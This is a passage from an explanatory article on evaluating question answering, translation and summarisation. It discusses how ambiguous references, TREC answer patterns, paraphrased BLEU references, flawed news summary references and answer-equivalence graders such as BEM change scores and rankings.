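The choice of reading can still change a score greatly. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 1,832 AmbigQA questions, after dropping 170 with conflicting annotations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 59.1% when they graded its answers against one randomly chosen reading of each question, and 75.6% when they accepted a correct answer under any reading. When they gave it a rewritten question that specified the chosen reading, it scored 68.7%. The smaller Qwen3-8B improved only from 33.1% to 33.7% with the rewritten questions, presumably because it often didn't know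 the answer under the chosen reading.

### Answers that change with time

The correct answer to "When does the next episode of iZombie air?" depends on when the question is asked. It was "February 26, 2018" at one time and "May 07, 2018" at another. EfficientQA's raters were told to imagine that such a question could have been asked at any time since the web began, and to call answers like these possibly correct. Min and colleagues' annotators instead rewrote such questions to ask about specific events, using up to three of the most recent ones before 2018. A question about "the new family guy season" became separate questions about seasons 14, 15 and 16.

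References for time-sensitive questions go out of date if no one updates them. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, searched the web for current answers to the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks. By July 2025, 24% of these questions in Natural Questions had outdated references, as did 64% in BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions. A benchmark from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, so a system that answers "India" is marked wrong.

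They also estimated how often eight language models would lose a point for giving the current answer. On Natural Questions, this happened on 10% to 16% of time-sensitive questions for seven of the models and on 24.1% for GPT-4o-mini. The GPT-4o-mini figure is hard to believe, because a model can lose a point this way only where the reference is outdated, and only 24.2% of the questions had outdated references. GPT-4o-mini would have had to give the July 2025 answer to almost all of those, a year after its release. It also extracted many of the "current" answers from the search results, so some of the agreement may come from comparing the model with itself. Human checkers found that about one in ten of the retrieved answers did not reflect the evidence, so the estimates of how many references are outdated are uncertain too.

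### How much detail a question calls for

Kamalloo and colleagues accept both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as answers to "where is the citrus bowl held this year?" Answering "the United States" would also be true, but few people would call it a good answer. How broad an acceptable answer can be depends on what the person asking wants to know.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, deal with this by ordering the references from most to least detailed. For the location of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, the order might be "Barbican Centre", "London", "UK". An answer counts as accurate if it matches any level. A separate score for informativeness falls with each step:

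informativeness = exp(−λ × (i − 1))

Here i is the level the answer matches, counted from the most detailed, and λ sets how quickly credit falls. With λ = 0.5, "Barbican Centre" scores 1, "London" 0.61 and "UK" 0.37. An answer that matches no level scores 0.

Yona and colleagues had a language model write the coarser references for about 12,000 questions. Accepting them made little difference to the scores of the models' ordinary answers, because models tend to give a specific answer even when it is wrong. When asked several times for Mark Bils's date of birth, ChatGPT gave different days in 1958. A method that samples several answers and reports what they have in common would give "1958", which is correct. With that method, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average.

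A grader can't confirm an answer that is more detailed than the reference without looking up the extra detail. If the reference is "1960" and the answer is "July 4, 1960", the reference doesn't show whether "July 4" is right. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, therefore accept answers less detailed than the reference and mark more detailed ones wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues count "July 4, 1960" as correct.

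People can disagree even about which of two answers is more detailed. Ellinger and Groh asked two annotators to compare the level of detail in 200 pairs of answers, with options for equal and incomparable pairs. The annotators agreed on 68% of the pairs.

### ListQA scores lists item by item

When the answer to a question is a list, NQ-Open gives full credit for a single item if that item is among the references. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) requires the complete list. The benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers contain three to ten items, all from Wikipedia tables. So that the answers don't change, each question covers settled history or states a period, as in "Which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024?"

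The scoring program splits the model's answer into items and pairs each with at most one reference item, choosing pairs to maximize total word overlap. A language model then judges each pair, so it can accept "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots". Unpaired items count as wrong. If the reference has four items and a model lists five, three of them correct, precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.67. A model that lists only one item, a correct one, gets an F1 of 0.40.

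The scores correlated closely with human grading (0.965 across 571 answers). Of the models tested without extended reasoning, GPT-5.4 did best, with an average F1 of 36.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 34.6%, but 84.7% when it also received the Wikipedia page behind each question. This 50-point jump strongly supports Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's conclusion that the models mainly struggle to recall the facts. However, the page also shows the model which items are in the answer key, so part of the jump could come from the model leaving out true items that the key lacks.

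An audit of 481 questions found errors in only 8 (1.7%), but it checked each reference against the same table the annotator had used. If the table omits an award that a film was nominated for, a reference with the same omission passes the audit, and a model that names the award loses precision for a correct answer.

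## The TREC question-answering track: references written as patterns

Evaluators can also build an answer key from systems' answers after people have judged them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did this starting in 1999 in the question-answering track of TREC, its series of Text REtrieval Conferences. Research groups ran their systems on the same questions and the same large collection of news articles, then sent the answers to NIST. The questions, such as "Who invented the paper clip?", called for short factual answers.

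### Judging each answer with its article

A system had to return each answer with the article that supported it. In the first three years, it could give five answers per question, in order of preference, and each could be a snippet with other words around the fact. A question's score was 1 divided by the position of the first correct answer, so a system whose first correct answer was in second place earned 0.5. NIST's assessors read the answers and decided which were correct.

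The source article mattered because a system can be right by luck. *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) gives the example of a question about the first black heavyweight champion. One system correctly answered "Jack Johnson", but it took the name from an article that only called Joe Louis the first African-American heavyweight since Johnson to get close to the title. That article doesn't show that Johnson was the first black champion. From the second year on, the assessors gave such answers a separate label, "unsupported".

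In 2002 NIST began asking for one exact answer per question because the snippets had become hard to defend. In 2001, one system was asked which US river is known as the Big Muddy and received credit for "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico". Under the new rules, assessors marked an answer "inexact" if it had extra words or lacked some of the needed ones, and only answers marked "right" counted.

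With this method, a correct answer that nobody had anticipated could still get credit, because a person read it. But this took a great deal of reading, and the readers didn't always agree.

### Assessors disagreed, but the rankings held

After the first track, Ellen Voorhees and Dawn Tice of NIST examined the method and found no serious flaws (TREC *Proceedings*, 1999). Their *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* (2000) adds that assessors legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question, but that comparisons between systems remained stable. When scores were based on one assessor's verdict per question, the resulting rankings of systems had an average Kendall's tau of 0.956 with the ranking from the final, combined verdicts.

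Voorhees's 2003 follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluation*, repeated an earlier test on the stricter 2002 task. Three assessors independently judged each of 15,948 pairs of answer and article, and they disagreed on 1,886 pairs, or 11.8%. This low rate makes the judging look more consistent than it was, because most of the answers were plainly wrong. At least one assessor chose a label other than "wrong" on only 3,725 pairs, and the assessors disagreed on about half of those.

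Many of the disputes were about form, and a third involved only the labels "right" and "inexact". When the question was whom Tom Cruise was married to, some assessors accepted "Kidman" and others wanted "Nicole Kidman". Voorhees's breakdown shows that 1,349 of the 1,886 disputes could change a score, because at least one assessor said "right" and at least one did not. In 466 of those, one said "right" and another said "wrong".

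The ranking still changed little. An assessor who insists on "Nicole Kidman" is strict with every system, so the scores move together. The average tau was 0.945 when systems were ranked by the number of correct answers, and 0.930 under the official score, which also rewarded systems for identifying which of their answers were reliable. NIST regards anything above 0.9 as acceptable. Across the three sets of single-assessor verdicts, 177 pairs of systems switched order under the official score compared with the combined verdicts, but only four of those pairs were 0.05 or more apart (on a scale from 0 to 1), and all were less than 0.07 apart.

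### How a pattern works

Assessors judged only the systems that took part, so a group that improved its system a month later had no one to judge the new answers. Joel Martin and Chris Lankester's team from Ottawa had this problem in the first year, when a sorting mistake in their answer file cut their score from about 0.52 to nearly 0. They rescored their answers automatically with NIST's file of judgments.

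Such a file is of limited use because, as TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains, different systems very seldom return exactly the same string. In document search, a program can look up an article's identifier to see whether an assessor has already judged it, but answers have no identifiers. As a "partial solution", NIST released answer patterns compiled from the judged answers, along with a program that accepts any string matching one of them.

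The patterns are regular expressions, a notation for describing many strings at once. For the question "When did Lenin die?", a pattern could look like this (the example is invented):

`(January|Jan\.) 21,? 1924|21 January 1924`

The vertical bar separates alternatives, and the question mark makes the comma optional. The backslash is needed because a full stop on its own would match any character, and the one after "Jan" should match only a full stop. The program looks for a match anywhere in the candidate answer.

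| Candidate | Correct? | EM with the reference "January 21, 1924" | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21, 1924 | yes | accepts | accepts |
| Jan. 21, 1924 | yes | rejects | accepts |
| Lenin died on 21 January 1924 | yes | rejects | accepts |
| 21st of January, 1924 | yes | rejects | rejects |
| January 21, 1924 or March 5, 1953 | no, it hedges between two dates | rejects | accepts |

Whoever writes the pattern can add "21st of January" once someone thinks of it. The problem in the last row is harder to fix because the pattern, like containment scoring, ignores the rest of the answer. The pattern also doesn't check whether the article supports the answer, so "Jack Johnson" passes with any article.

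### Patterns against NIST's own assessors

Lin checked how well the released patterns reproduced the official rankings. For the 67 sets of answers submitted in 2002, the ranking by patterns had a tau of 0.820 with the official ranking by number of correct answers. For 2003, the tau was 0.807. Replacing the assessors with patterns therefore changed the 2002 ranking a good deal more than replacing one assessor with another.

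NIST also released lists of the articles that assessors had accepted as support. Requiring a listed article as well as a matching string raised the tau to 0.883 for 2003 but left it at 0.817 for 2002. With both requirements, 192 of the 2,211 pairs of 2002 submissions came out in the wrong order. In 38 of those pairs, the official scores differed by more than 0.05, the minimum difference that Voorhees had estimated was needed to be confident that one system was better than another.

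These figures slightly understate how well the patterns identify correct answers, because the assessors also marked down answers with poor support or surplus words, which a pattern cannot detect. Some systems found their answers on the web and then looked for a news article to support them. One such system, built by Lin's earlier team, could not find a supporting article for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers. If the patterns give full credit for those answers, they inflate the system's score by up to a third.

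### The 2023 re-test

Kamalloo and colleagues later compared pattern matching with the judgments of people who assessed only whether an answer was correct. After re-scoring NQ-Open, they used CuratedTREC 2002, the 444 questions left after its compilers manually removed ambiguous and outdated ones from the 2002 set.

Seven of the twelve systems could answer these questions without further training. Five searched the original collection of about a million news articles, and the two InstructGPT settings answered without searching any documents. The seven systems produced 1,872 distinct answers. Two annotators judged each answer, and a third settled the 150 disagreements (8.0%). The first two annotators' kappa was 0.84, compared with 0.73 on NQ-Open, probably because so many of the disagreements on NQ-Open came from ambiguous questions.

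The patterns understated accuracy by an average of 9.9 points relative to human verdicts. On NQ-Open, EM had understated it by 24 points, or by 18 for the search-based systems alone. The ranking of the seven systems also held, except for the two InstructGPT settings. People again rated the few-shot setting above the zero-shot one, while BEM and InstructGPT, as graders, again scored the zero-shot setting higher. GPT-4 did too, though it had scored the two equally on NQ-Open.

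Kamalloo and colleagues also obtained the original 2002 submissions from TREC's organisers and scored them with the same patterns. The best, LCCmain2002, a heavily engineered system that predates neural question answering, scored 88.1%, and the next best, pris2002, scored 62.4%. LCCmain2002 beat all seven current systems on this measure and led those that searched the articles by about 20 points. It stayed ahead when BEM, InstructGPT or GPT-4 was the grader, and only human judges ranked the InstructGPT settings above it.

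The size of the few-shot setting's lead over LCCmain2002 is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. Kamalloo and colleagues report an accuracy of 92% for the few-shot setting and a lead of 2.9 points. Adding 2.9 points to LCCmain2002's 88.1% gives only 91.0%, and an accuracy that rounds to 92% would mean a lead of at least 3.4 points.

A larger weakness of the comparison is that the annotators judged the answers of the seven current systems, while LCCmain2002 seems to have kept its score from the patterns. InstructGPT's lead of 2.9 points is 13 questions out of 444. LCCmain2002 failed the patterns on 53 questions, so if human judges had accepted 13 of those answers, the two systems would be level. The patterns probably rejected fewer correct answers from LCCmain2002 than from InstructGPT, because LCCmain2002's answers had helped to shape them. Still, the safe conclusion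 is that a language model without search had roughly caught up with the best system of 2002, and that the pattern-based scores did not show this.

### Why patterns do better than a list of strings

Part of the advantage comes from the notation. About half of EM's false rejections on NQ-Open came from differences in wording, and a pattern can allow for an optional first name, another date format or a sentence around the answer.

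The source of the answers also matters. For each question, NQ-Open's references are the answers that up to five annotators marked on one Wikipedia page. The 2002 patterns drew on 67 sets of answers, taken from a million articles and often the web, and assessors had read all of these answers. Even as a plain list of strings, that pool would probably have covered more correct answers than NQ-Open's references do.

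The questions also differ, since NIST's staff selected the 2002 questions and corrected their spelling and grammar, and the compilers of CuratedTREC then removed the ambiguous ones. Kamalloo and colleagues stress the notation, but their two experiments differ in notation, pool and questions, so they don't show how much of the drop from 24 points to 9.9 is due to the patterns themselves. A direct test would be to write patterns for the same 301 NQ-Open questions, using only the existing references, and rescore the same answers.

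### What a pattern inherits from its pool

A pattern built around "Peking" still rejects "Jicheng" unless some system in the pool gave that answer or the pattern's writer thought of it. The brmson project, which maintains CuratedTREC, writes in the notes to its *Reference QA Benchmarking Dataset* that people should ideally do all the grading, because legitimate answers nobody had thought of turn up from time to time and some patterns accept too much.

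The project also warns that the patterns in a larger, uncurated version of its dataset are biased by type of question. Names and years usually pass, but it suspects that almost no numerical quantities do. Lin's example of Nigeria's population shows why quantities are difficult. Some journalists round it to the nearest million, others give the census figure, and others use a projection. A system that is good at quantities could therefore score lower than one that is good at names.

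Lin measured how a system outside the pool is scored, focusing mainly on the lists of articles. A person answered the first hundred questions of 2002 by searching the collection, which should have earned a score close to 100%. The answers scored 53% when judged with NIST's patterns and lists together. The lists averaged fewer than four articles per question, and Lin found many suitable articles missing from them.

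Lin then took each submission, deleted the articles that only its own team had contributed, and scored it again as if the team had never taken part. Every score fell, and the best submission of 2003 dropped from 64.9% to 44.6%, and from first place to seventh. Lin concluded that researchers should not use these resources to compare new systems with each other or with the old ones. Lin left the patterns unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show how many points a new system loses because of unforeseen wording.

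In 2002, NIST's assessors marked 58.0% of pris2002's answers right, and 54.2% of those from another submission called exactanswer. On CuratedTREC, the patterns gave them 62.4% and 54.0%. The patterns therefore scored these two systems from the original pool about as high as the assessors did, or higher, but their scores for the 2023 systems were 9.9 points below human judgment. This fits the idea that patterns work best on the answers they came from, but the evidence is weak because CuratedTREC has fewer questions and NIST's assessors also required answers to be supported and exact.

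Lin suggested using the known answers to search the collection for more supporting articles. For example, only 28 articles contain both "Pompeii" and "Vesuvius", few enough for a person to read quickly. The method is less reliable when an article gives the answer in different words. One article from Thursday, January 20, 1994, says that Friday is the 70th anniversary of Lenin's death. A reader can work out the date from that, but a search for "Lenin" and "1924" would miss the article. Lin and Katz (2006) also judged the existing TREC resources inadequate and built a reusable collection by hand.

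## Translation and summarisation: the quality of human references

A TREC pattern can cover the usual ways to write a date, but nobody can write one that covers every good translation of a sentence. If a sentence allows three wordings at each of six points, it has 3⁶ = 729 acceptable versions, even with the word order fixed. Summaries vary even more, because two good writers can also pick different facts from the same article. Yet a benchmark usually has one reference per sentence or article, and often scores a system's output by how many words it shares with that reference.

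Translators' choices of wording lean in one direction. If they varied at random, they would do little harm, because good and bad luck would mostly even out between systems over a couple of thousand sentences.

### Why ordinary references favour literal translations

Translators tend to work phrase by phrase and keep the word order and sentence structure of the original. Linguists call the result "translationese". Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, argue that references written in translationese unfairly favour systems that translate the same way.

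Here is an invented example, adapted from a headline in their test set. A German headline says that churches in Harlem are in difficulty and that the bells of St. Martin's have stopped. Its verb is "kämpfen", which can mean "struggle" or "fight". Two systems translate it into English:

- Literal and wrong: "The bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem fight"
- Free and right: "With Harlem's churches in trouble, the bells of St. Martin's no longer ring"

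The ordinary reference is "The bells of St. Martin's fall silent as churches in Harlem struggle". To combine its four shares of matching sequences, BLEU multiplies them and takes the fourth root. Neither candidate is shorter than this reference, so the length penalty doesn't apply. Leaving out punctuation and capitals, the calculation is:

Literal: (11/12 × 10/11 × 9/10 × 8/9)^(1/4) = 0.90

Free: (7/13 × 5/12 × 3/11 × 2/10)^(1/4) = 0.33

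Now suppose that someone paraphrases the reference as "Churches in Harlem are struggling, so the bells of St. Martin's no longer ring".

| Candidate | BLEU, ordinary reference | BLEU, paraphrased reference | BLEU, both references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal and wrong | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| Free and right | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

Scoring against the paraphrase alone ranks the two candidates correctly, but scoring against both references does not. With several references, BLEU counts a sequence as matching if it occurs in any of them, so the literal candidate keeps every match it had with the ordinary reference.

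### Paraphrased references for 1,997 sentences

Freitag and colleagues tested the idea on the 22 systems that translated English news into German at WMT in 2019. WMT is the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups translate the same texts and people rate the results.

Freitag and colleagues first paid a translation service for a second reference for each of the 1,997 sentences. Ten linguists did the work without dictionaries or machine translation, using software that stopped them from pasting text. Other linguists then paraphrased both references. In a trial on 100 sentences, they changed very little, so the researchers told them to change as much as they could without altering the meaning, for example by starting at a different point in the sentence.

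Raters also scored the references themselves, from 0 to 100, for how well they expressed the meaning of the English. The table shows these ratings and Kendall's tau between BLEU's ranking of the 22 systems and the human ranking.

| Reference used for BLEU | Rating of the reference | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT reference | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the original | 81.8 | 0.79 |
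| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |
| Better-rated translation for each sentence | 92.8 | 0.78 |
| Better-rated paraphrase for each sentence | 89.1 | 0.78 |
| Best-rated of all four for each sentence | 95.3 | 0.79 |
| Both translations together | – | 0.75 |
| Both paraphrases together | – | 0.79 |
| All four together | – | 0.75 |

With 22 systems there are 231 pairs, and the gain from 0.72 to 0.79 means that BLEU puts about 24 of them in the wrong order instead of about 32. Many of the 231 pairs are easy because they compare a strong system with a weak one. The difference is clearer among the seven systems that people rated highest. With the original reference, BLEU gets 8 of their 21 pairs wrong and places Facebook's system, which people put first, sixth. With the paraphrased reference, Facebook comes first and no pair is in the wrong order, though two are tied.

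However, the top three systems score between 14.9 and 15.1 with the paraphrase, and another set of sentences could easily reorder them. The better evidence is that the result held on a second test set, WMT's 2018 English–German task, where paraphrasing raised BLEU's tau from 0.75 to 0.91.

Freitag and colleagues also compared three of their own systems. One had learned only from existing translations, while the other two had also learned from ordinary German text, which makes a system's output more natural. People rated those two higher (86.1 and 87.8, against 84.5). With the original reference, BLEU gave the highest score to the system that had learned only from translations (39.4, against 34.6 and 37.9). With the paraphrased reference, BLEU ranked the three systems in the same order as people did (12.5, 12.7 and 12.9). Researchers who relied on BLEU may therefore have rejected methods that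 improved translation.

The matching phrases help to explain this. In the Facebook system's output, the four-token sequence that most often matched the ordinary references was ", sagte er ." ("he said" with its punctuation), with 28 matches. With the paraphrases, the top sequences included "Wheeling, West Virginia" and "von Christine Blasey Ford". The paraphrases produce far fewer matches, which is why the scores drop from the forties to the teens, but more of those matches concern what the sentence is about.

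The paraphrases rank systems better even though raters considered them less accurate. Freitag and colleagues suspect that a freely worded sentence is harder to check against the source. Some of the paraphrases may also have lost a little of the meaning. Either way, the most accurate reference is not necessarily the most useful one for scoring. All of these results are for English into German, and they could differ for a language pair with very different word order.

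### News summaries that people rated below the systems' own

The references in summarisation had a more basic problem, in that nobody had written them as summaries for a benchmark. CNN/DM, a standard dataset, uses the bullet points that CNN and the Daily Mail publish with their articles. XSUM uses the bold opening sentence of BBC articles.

Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had crowdworkers rate these references alongside summaries from 18 model set-ups, using 100 articles from each dataset. Three of them judged whether each summary was faithful, meaning that the article supported it, and rated its coherence and relevance from 1 to 5. Pegasus is a summariser trained on the datasets' own references, and InstructGPT here means the largest of the three sizes tested.

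| Summaries | CNN/DM: faithful | Coherence | Relevance | XSUM: faithful | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 84% | 3.20 | 3.94 | 37% | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 97% | 3.93 | 4.38 | 57% | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| InstructGPT, no examples | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 | 97% | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| InstructGPT, five examples | 98% | 4.13 | 4.49 | 77% | 4.83 | 4.33 |

The XSUM figure of 37% partly results from how the dataset was made. Its compilers removed each article's opening sentence and used it as the reference, so a name or number that appears only in that sentence has no support in the remaining text. Even if the sentence is true, a model that imitates it will learn to add details that it can't find in the text. This seems to happen fast, as five example references lowered InstructGPT's faithfulness from 97% to 77%.

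Flawed references also make overlap measures less reliable. On XSUM, the tau between ROUGE-L's ranking of the systems and the human ranking for faithfulness was −0.27, so ROUGE-L tended slightly to rank less faithful systems higher. On CNN/DM, where the references were reasonably relevant, its tau with human ratings of relevance was 0.72.

Zhang and colleagues then hired freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each dataset in about 50 words, at $4 an article. Raters found 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated ROUGE-L on XSUM with the new summaries as references, its correlation with faithfulness went from negative to clearly positive. They plot this correlation but don't give its value, and they tested only this measure on the dataset where the old references were worst. Each article also had three new summaries instead of one old one,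 so having more references may have helped, as well as having better ones.

### More references or better ones

For translation, better references help more than additional ones. The two ordinary translations give a tau of 0.72 and 0.76 separately and 0.75 together, so using both is no better than using the stronger one alone. Adding both paraphrases leaves tau at 0.75, for the reason in the Harlem example. A single paraphrase gives 0.79. The gap of 0.04 corresponds to only about five pairs of systems, but it is consistent with the results for the top seven.

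By contrast, *BLEUBERI*, a 2025 study of BLEU as a measure of how well models follow open-ended instructions, found that BLEU agreed better with human preferences when it had more references, all written by language models. References from stronger models helped more, so quality still mattered. This is compatible with the finding for translation. Answers to an open request can differ in content, so each new one covers more of what a good answer might contain, whereas translations of one sentence must say the same thing and tend to say it in the same style.

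Someone with money for one more set of translation references should therefore buy paraphrased references, as Freitag and colleagues also recommend. Choosing the better of two paraphrases for each sentence costs more than twice as much and helps only some measures. One of these is YiSi-1, which compares the meanings of words using a language model and improved from 0.84 to 0.86.

Even excellent references can make overlap scores misleading. Zhang and colleagues asked six people to choose between summaries by the freelancers and by InstructGPT. Overall they liked the two equally, but they hardly agreed with each other (an alpha of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). InstructGPT copied stretches averaging about 12 words from the article, compared with about 2 for the freelancers. Scoring InstructGPT by its overlap with the freelancers' summaries would penalise it for a difference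 in style that readers, taken together, didn't mind.

### Scoring translations without a reference, 2025 and 2026

Another option is to drop the reference and have a model judge the translation against the source text. WMT tests such graders every year by comparing their scores with human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 14 language pairs with professional references. In the table, the system score measures how well a grader picks the better of two translation systems, and the passage score measures how well it picks the better of two translations of one passage.

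| Grader | Uses a reference? | System score | Passage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (OpenAI's o3 with a prompt) | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 (trained on human ratings) | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF (overlap of character sequences) | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| Sentinel-cand (sees only the translation) | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |

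A good language model can now rank systems without a reference. GPT-4.1 did this as well without one as TASER did with one. References still help when scoring single passages, where TASER gained 0.05 from them. GPT-4.1 scored no better on single passages than Sentinel-cand, a grader that is deliberately given neither the source nor the reference.

Simple overlap metrics did surprisingly well on passages, beating trained metrics that had outranked them in recent years. Lavie and colleagues can't fully explain this result. They note that the texts were longer than before and that the organisers had chosen them to be difficult.

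Reference-free graders are also easy to exploit. A developer can generate several translations, grade each one and submit the highest scorer, which will often be one that the grader overrates. For this reason Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that their automatic ranking might favour systems that select their output this way, and said that the human ranking would replace it. This also works with graders that need a reference, since a system's other attempts can serve as references. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems tuned to such graders, the system score of COMET22, a trained grader that uses references, rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed.

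All these figures treat the human ratings as correct, but human annotators can miss many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) had highly skilled professional translators mark errors in translations that WMT's annotators had already checked. The professionals found 90% of the errors that the annotators had marked, but the annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. Some of the errors that automatic graders seem to flag wrongly may therefore be real ones that the annotators missed. This is unlikely to explain all the apparent false flags, since *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 19.8% of the errors flagged by xCOMET, an automatic error detector, overlapped with one that a person had marked.

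In its test of graders, WMT (2026) replaced translations written from scratch with machine translations that people had corrected, or with "pseudo-references" that software generated and selected. Czech–Ukrainian had no references. The new references are cheaper, but Freitag and colleagues' results give reason to worry about them. A corrected machine translation probably keeps much of the machine's wording, so overlap measures may give higher scores to systems that resemble the one that produced the draft. WMT labels each reference by type, so researchers can check for this.

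Graders that need no reference are getting smaller. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found in *CompactQE* that open models with under 30 billion parameters ranked translation systems better than older trained graders did. According to the programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page, the conference's 2026 findings are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

### Reddit questions with no single answer

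A translation must at least convey what the source says. Many questions put to language models have no source text to constrain the answer, so we learn almost nothing from overlap scores. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, gave four open models 11,515 questions from the Reddit forum AskReddit. One of the four, Llama-3.1-8B, also wrote the reference for each question by summarising people's replies.

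| Model | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L (F1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.57% | 0.06% | 6.89% | 99.20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.71% | 0.29% | 9.72% | 99.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.58% | 0.62% | 11.54% | 99.47% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.17% | 0.68% | 13.16% | 99.51% |

BLEU-4, the usual form of BLEU, is below 1% for every model, but good answers can score this low too. For "What's the strangest unsolved mystery?", the reference describes a discussion in which the replies present various cases, including the pyramids, Dyatlov Pass, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, while the models had to give a direct answer in under 50 words. If a person answered "Dyatlov Pass", both words would match the reference. But the reference has 39 words, so BLEU's length penalty would multiply the score by exp(1 − 39/2), or about 0.00000001.

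The cosine similarity scores reported by Krishnappa and colleagues compare numerical representations of the two texts. They stay high whatever the answer contains, so they can't show that it agrees with the reference. Gemma answered the mystery question with Amelia Earhart's disappearance, which the reference never mentions, and scored 99.52%, above its average. GPT-OSS-20B answered a question about common words at work with a bare list of words and got 97.95%. Krishnappa and colleagues conclude from the scores that the models kept the meaning and changed the words, but a separate model that checked whether each answer followed from the reference found that only 3% to 9% did. It found that the reference neither supported nor contradicted most of the answers.

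The study also ranks Mistral-7B above the larger GPT-OSS-20B on every measure. But people didn't rate the models' answers, so the ranking may only reflect which model's answers look most like a summary by Llama.

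## Graders that judge whether two answers mean the same

About half of the correct answers that exact match rejected on NQ-Open differed from a reference only in wording. To accept them, a grader must treat answers such as "Tim Cook" and "Timothy Donald Cook" as equivalent. Researchers first tried longer lists of names, then small trained models, and since 2023 they have mostly used large language models.

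### Aliases from a knowledge base

*What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) keeps exact match (EM) but expands each set of reference answers with every alias found in Freebase, a large database of people, places and things. If the reference is "Sun Life Stadium", then "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Stadium" and the stadium's other names also count as correct. For TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions, the paper uses aliases that the benchmark's makers had already collected from Wikipedia.

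The average number of references per NQ-Open question rose from 1.7 to 13, and the EM score of a system that copies its answers from Wikipedia passages rose from 34.9% to 36.4%. On TriviaQA, where 93% of the answers are named entities, the score rose from 49.9% to 54.7%. Si and colleagues read 50 newly accepted answers from each of three benchmarks and judged 145 of the 150 correct.

So adding aliases is safe, but it recovers few of the missed points. When people re-scored DPR, a system of the same design, its score on NQ-Open rose by 12.9 points, while aliases recover only 1.5. A database of names can't account for extra words, a different level of detail or a fact that nobody listed.

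An alias can also name the right thing without answering the question. One SQuAD question asks for Everton football club's semi-official nickname, "the people's club", and the database offers "Everton F. C." as an alternative, which is the club's name and not its nickname. When Si and colleagues used aliases to find extra training passages for SQuAD, 16 of the 50 they checked were wrong.

### BEM and the definition of an equivalent answer

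In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) define answer equivalence relative to the question, since the question affects whether one wording can replace another. Under their definition, a candidate can replace the reference if it has at least the same relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessively superfluous. For example, "secondary school" can replace "secondary school teachers" if the question already asks which teachers are retiring.

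Whether one answer can replace another depends on which one is the reference. When asked which acquired condition results in immunodeficiency, a system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", and raters accepted this in place of the reference "HIV/AIDS". If the longer answer were the reference, the shorter one would leave out the medication, but token F1 would give the same score in both cases.

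Bulian and colleagues collected SQuAD answers that had failed EM and asked raters whether each was completely different from the reference and, if not, whether it could replace it. This produced 23,260 ratings of 17,655 examples, and two ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time. They then trained BERT, a small language model, on 9,090 of the examples to predict the raters' judgments. They called the trained model BEM, and it is one of the graders that Kamalloo and colleagues later tested.

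| Grader | Agreement with raters on the test examples |
|---|---|
| EM | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 70.3% |
| Token F1, cut-off at 0.5 | 76.0% |
| Token F1, best cut-off | 82.9% |
| BEM | 89.7% |

The set contains only answers that EM rejects, so EM's 54.7% is the share that the raters also rejected. BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, does worse than counting shared words. Bulian and colleagues also checked 300 answers to NQ-Open questions themselves and agreed with BEM on 87%.

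All of BEM's training examples were short spans copied from a passage. Bulian and colleagues warned that BEM would generally accept a more specific answer, even if the added detail might be false. BEM later accepted unsupported claims in InstructGPT's long answers, which fits that warning.

BEM's definition also leaves out unlisted answers. A rater following the instructions would reject "Jicheng" at the first question, as completely different from "Peking".

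### PEDANTS and the rules of trivia competitions

Quiz organisers have had to decide for decades how much detail an answer needs, in front of contestants who complain if the rulings are inconsistent. Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *PEDANTS*, borrowed their rules from NAQT, which runs quiz tournaments for schools and adults, and from the television show *Jeopardy!*, and added those of the EfficientQA contest. They dropped rules about things like pronunciation and ended up with seven:

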